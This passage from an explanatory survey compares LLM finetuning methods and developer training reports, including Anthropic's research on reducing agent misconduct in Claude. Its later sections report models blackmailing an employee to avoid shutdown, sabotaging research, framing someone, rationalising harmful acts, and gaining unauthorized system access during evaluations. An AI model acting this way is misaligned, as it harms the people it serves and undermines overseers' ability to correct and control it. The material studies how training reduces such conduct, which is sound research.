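| SFT, then SPIN | 45.1% | 43.0% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| SFT, then Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.6% | 46.9% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

Self-Rewarding PPO did best on all four measures, and further SFT mostly made the model worse. SPIN gave mixed results, roughly as expected if labeling the model's own answers as bad adds little information.

The gains were less consistent in other tests. With 9,000 GPT-4 answers added to Mistral's demonstrations, Self-Rewarding PPO raised the model's win rate from 16.2% to 21.2%, but the length-corrected win rate fell slightly, from 22.6% to 21.7%. The same happened with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so longer answers probably explain much of the apparent improvement in win rate. With the original demonstrations, the method lowered Llama's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, answered with written-out reasoning, from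 25.7% to 18.3%. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the base model is small or the demonstrations are poor.

The Self-Rewarding PPO paper includes one comparison with a reward model trained on preferences. On a test of following precise instructions, Llama scored 28.4% after SFT, 31.1% after PPO with a publicly available preference reward model, and 41.5% after Self-Rewarding PPO. A reward from demonstrations alone can therefore beat a reward from preferences on some tasks. But this test checks whether an answer meets stated requirements, such as a word count, and preference data may add little there. The paper gives no AlpacaEval win rate for the preference-trained version, so the experiment doesn't show which model would do better on open-ended requests, where preferences should help most.

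## What developers report from training deployed models

Companies that release language models usually finetune them on both demonstrations and preference data, in several stages, and some publish a model's scores after each stage. Their reports cover larger models and far more data than most academic experiments, so they are useful evidence of what each kind of training adds in practice. Detailed reports are scarce, however. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tülu 3* that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its finetuning data by November 2024.

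### What each stage added to Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. Training began with SFT, followed by DPO on preference data that compared the SFT model's answers with those of other language models. The final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer only if a check confirms it is correct. The table gives scores for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, and for Meta's chat model built from the same base model.

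| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
| Following precise instructions | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| Competition math | 63.4% | 59.9% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Grade-school math | 93.6% | 94.2% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| MMLU | 84.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.7% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
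| Average of all ten scores | 77.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% | 79.0% |

With SFT alone, Tülu 3 came within 1.5 points of Meta's chat model on average. The later stages, DPO and RLVR, each mostly improved what their training signal measured. DPO raised the win rate by 19.4 points, about four-fifths of its total gain on the nine scores other than safety. The other eight rose by only about half a point on average, and competition math got worse. RLVR raised competition math by 7.4 points, again about four-fifths of the stage's total gain, but raised the win rate by only 1.6 points.

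Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two win rates imply that the judge would prefer the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's about 69% of the time. In 2022, OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT model 73% of the time. The judges, requests and methods differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, preference data remained useful even with better demonstrations and a much stronger base model.

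The safety score, by contrast, was highest after SFT. Preference training greatly reduced harmful answers in Janiak and colleagues' experiments, but their SFT model had not been trained on any safety examples. Lambert and colleagues collected data for safety along with other skills, and the demonstrations seem to have taught most of what these six tests measure.

The developers consulted all ten tests while choosing data and settings, so some of the gains may not carry over to other tests. They also set aside tests that they didn't look at during development, but none of those measured safety. The DPO stage added comparisons, answers from other models and extra training time all at once, so their effects can't be separated using the scores. The SFT score doesn't show what imitating people can achieve, because the training data included synthetic answers, presumably from models that had already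 had preference training.

### Mellum 2 and training without a preference stage

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained its Mellum 2 models without preference training. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe SFT followed by RLVR on about 260,000 prompts. They explain that a program can check the answer to every prompt, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have dominated the training signal. This approach suits a coding assistant because tests can show whether code works.

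The training still depended on some less objective judgments. One of the graders used during reinforcement learning was a language model that scored free-form text, and such a model's scores reflect its biases. The SFT data also included examples written by other language models.

JetBrains released two versions of the model. The instruct version answers directly, and the thinking version writes out its reasoning first. GPT-5.2 judged the last four tests in the table.

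| Test | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after RLVR | Thinking, after SFT | Thinking, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 29.9% | 41.7% | 20.0% | 58.4% |
| Tool use over several turns | 43.1% | 66.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% |
| Competitive programming | 30.9% | 37.2% | 75.1% | 69.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 69.3% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Win rate against Qwen2.5-7B's chat version | 66.7% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 69.5% |
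| False premises detected | 24.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Harmful answers (lower is better) | 8.4% | 23.1% | 12.2% | 20.6% |
| Safe requests answered | 78.3% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |

Mellum 2's instruct model beat another company's chat model in two-thirds of comparisons after SFT alone, which shows how much demonstrations can improve a model in the area they cover. JetBrains wrote this test itself, using the kind of requests programmers make, and Mellum 2 was only average for its size on general conversation tests. RLVR greatly improved math and tool use but raised the instruct model's win rate by only 1.4 points, much as it had with Tülu 3. The thinking model gained 5.1 points. Checkable rewards seem to be a weak substitute for preference data on open-ended requests, but JetBrains did not train the version with a preference stage that would be needed to confirm this.

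The developers also had to fix a style problem by hand. In an early run, the instruct model began to fill its answers with remarks such as "wait" and "let me check", presumably because reasoning aloud helped it reach correct answers. Kojic and colleagues reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, math answers contained an average of 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Human judges would probably have disliked the rambling without anyone writing a rule against it, but a program that checks only the final answer rewards rambling and concise solutions equally.

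Harmful answers nearly tripled in the instruct model during RLVR. Kojic and colleagues call this consistent with a known tendency of preference training to weaken refusals, but Mellum 2 had no preference stage, so that can't be the cause here. A more likely explanation is that the reinforcement-learning data covered code, math, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, but not safety. The training also had no KL penalty to preserve the refusals the SFT version had learned from safety demonstrations. Ren and colleagues had seen a similar loss of refusals after SFT on math reasoning. Training for other abilities can evidently weaken refusals, whether it uses imitation or rewards.

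### How preference training left a gap in Claude

RLHF had not prepared Anthropic's Claude 4 models to work as agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly when tested as agents in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, an agent learns from emails that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle canceled the shutdown.

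In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this misconduct occurred mainly because Claude's training didn't cover it, rather than because training had rewarded it by accident. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behavior was chat-based RLHF, with no tool use. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning also made misconduct rarer, which it probably wouldn't have done if earlier rewards had caused the problem.

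### Demonstrations that include reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct in Sonnet 4 by finetuning it on examples of good behavior. They generated thousands of scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined to misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misconduct in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

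They then generated new answers with instructions added to the prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model would learn to answer that way without them. As before, the AI declined to misbehave in every transcript, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on these answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

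| Finetuning data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| The AI declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI declines and discusses its ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of answers | not reported | 19% |

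Kutasov and colleagues infer that the reasons in a demonstration matter more than the action. The comparison doesn't fully isolate reasons, because the added instructions also favored particular values, including deference to people. In an example without those instructions, the AI also gives reasons for refusing to sabotage a rival, but it spends much of the answer on how dangerous the rival's methods are. The new answers may have worked better because they contained more or better reasoning, or a clearer commitment to human oversight. The experiment does show that demonstrations of the same action can have very different effects.

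The researchers also tried selecting demonstration transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but the result was even worse than 15%. They suspect that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such scenarios. A reward model can reflect people's judgments only about the kinds of behavior they have judged, or similar ones.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

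Training on scenarios that closely resemble a test can improve the test result without fixing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defenses to act more freely without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than staff could respond. But an earlier automated response had cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new limit, explains why the operators and executives should set it, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

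Training on three million tokens of such advice, from conversations in which the model took no actions, reduced its misconduct as an agent as much as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior.

Results from released models are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Anthropic used the newer methods. Anthropic also changed other training data, tasks and rewards between these models, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence for the effect of the advice data.

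To make the advice data, Claude first wrote a prompt from part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. It revised the prompt to sound more like a real user, then drafted an answer with the help of temporary instructions. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Skipping the prompt revision raised misconduct to only 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

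The size of this effect is surprising because the drafts already came from a capable model instructed to follow the constitution. It suggests that a developer who tests an ordinary set of demonstrations could easily underestimate how well training on demonstrations can work. The rewriting in effect replaces an acceptable answer with a better one, which shows how much judgment a demonstration can contain. People set the standard by writing the constitution, but a model that had been through preference training applied it.

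Most of these experiments used SFT because it was quick to test. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. In these experiments, the choice of situations and the standard for a good answer may have mattered more than whether the model learned from imitation or rewards.

### Training on documents before demonstrations

Anthropic also trains models on synthetic documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories. The model learns to predict their text, as in pretraining, before any training on chat demonstrations. Some documents discuss Claude's constitution, and others are fiction about AIs that behave well. The aim is to change the model's predictions about how an AI behaves, which may come partly from science fiction.

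Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misconduct, although the stories didn't target blackmail or the other test scenarios. With a larger collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The models in the comparison then received the same kind of general chat training. In other experiments, blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Documents are thus much less efficient per token than the advice data, though the two experiments started from different models and measured different things.

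Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did. The researchers turned each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the chats remembered less of the constitution and made up more about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that a chat full of new facts may also teach the assistant to invent things. Documents had a smaller advantage on open-ended questions about values.

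Some of the stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological skills matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect. The training also didn't lead models to fully adopt the constitution as their own. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

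### How documents change what demonstrations teach

A set of demonstrations usually fits more than one principle, and the SFT loss doesn't determine which one the model will apply elsewhere. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that training on documents beforehand can determine this. The researchers wrote two descriptions of a model's values. Both included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a love of affordable things and the other by a love of American things. The researchers trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents about a different description, then trained both on identical demonstrations of the cheese preferences.

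The copy that had learned about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, apparently because the cheese demonstrations led the model to act on the principle in the documents.

Li and colleagues then applied the method, which they call model spec midtraining, to the agent tests. Their documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations that followed were conversations with one question, one answer and no tools.

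| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Adding 41 million tokens of documents also let Qwen2.5 reach the same level of misconduct with about a fortieth as many demonstrations. But with 80,000 demonstrations instead of 1,250, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct with or without the documents, provided the demonstrations included reasoning. The test was then too easy to show any remaining difference.

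Li and colleagues also tested what the documents should contain. They started from five bare rules, then added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules of the same total length. Both additions reduced misconduct. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules.

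These experiments used open models, not a deployed Claude. They are relevant to the comparison with RLHF because they show another way to supply information that demonstrations lack. Documents can directly state a principle that preference pairs convey through judgments about particular answers. It is easier to state principles for honesty or accepting a shutdown than to state what makes a joke funny or a list of career ideas helpful, so documents may be more useful for teaching conduct than for improving the quality of answers.

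### Whether the gains last through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes last and could undo what a model has learned from documents and demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three were first trained on documents about the constitution, then on either the same general SFT, demonstrations focused on harmlessness, or demonstrations of answers about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make them less harmful. The advantage of the documents and better demonstrations lasted throughout, and the researchers concluded that reinforcement learning built on it.

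The formula for the RLHF optimum gives one reason to expect this, since it reweights the model that training starts from. In the three-answer example, training on documents might first have lowered the harmful answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.10 and raised the other two in proportion. If so, RLHF would have brought the harmful answer down to about 0.005 instead of 0.02. Without a KL penalty, the theoretical optimum does not depend on the starting model, and some developers, including JetBrains, now leave the penalty out.

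The experiment is also a weak test of whether the gains last, because its reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. Training on code and math might still reduce the gains, as it seems to have done with Mellum 2's refusals. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning and probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating.

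Kutasov and colleagues found a simple way to make safety training in reinforcement learning cover more situations. They took ordinary chat tasks with harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. Although the tools were of no use for the requests, misconduct in the agent tests fell faster during training. They call the reduction substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" where they describe the experiment, and the more modest description seems safer. The result resembles the earlier finding that varied prompts help SFT generalize to renamed Sokoban commands.

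Anthropic now combines all of these methods, using documents, demonstrations of constitutional answers to hard questions, and reinforcement learning on varied tasks. Kutasov and colleagues report that each helps reduce misconduct. Their findings support broader and better training of every kind, and give developers little reason to drop preference training.

### Results outside the test scenarios

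Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests of agent misconduct, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out harmful behavior in situations the tests don't cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which later Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

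In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 document from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the success of the advice data was unusual. *Teaching Claude Why* presents the techniques that worked best out of many variants, and its least successful dataset produced the kind of narrow learning that Lindsey describes.

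Selection also helps explain more optimistic results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the best training methods AI systems devised for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn conversations, and on larger models. But those were the best of many methods, and each targeted a problem that researchers could already measure. A developer can test many datasets against a known failure and keep one that generalizes, but can't do this for a failure that no test has yet revealed.

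Lindsey's update raises another difficulty for training on reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their thinking, so their text may become a poorer guide to why they act. In Kutasov and colleagues' data, "reasoning" meant the explanation shown to the user, and a model could learn to give admirable explanations that don't determine what it does. The fall in blackmail suggests that the explanations had some influence on the model's actions in those tests, but tests that examine only text couldn't establish this for other situations.
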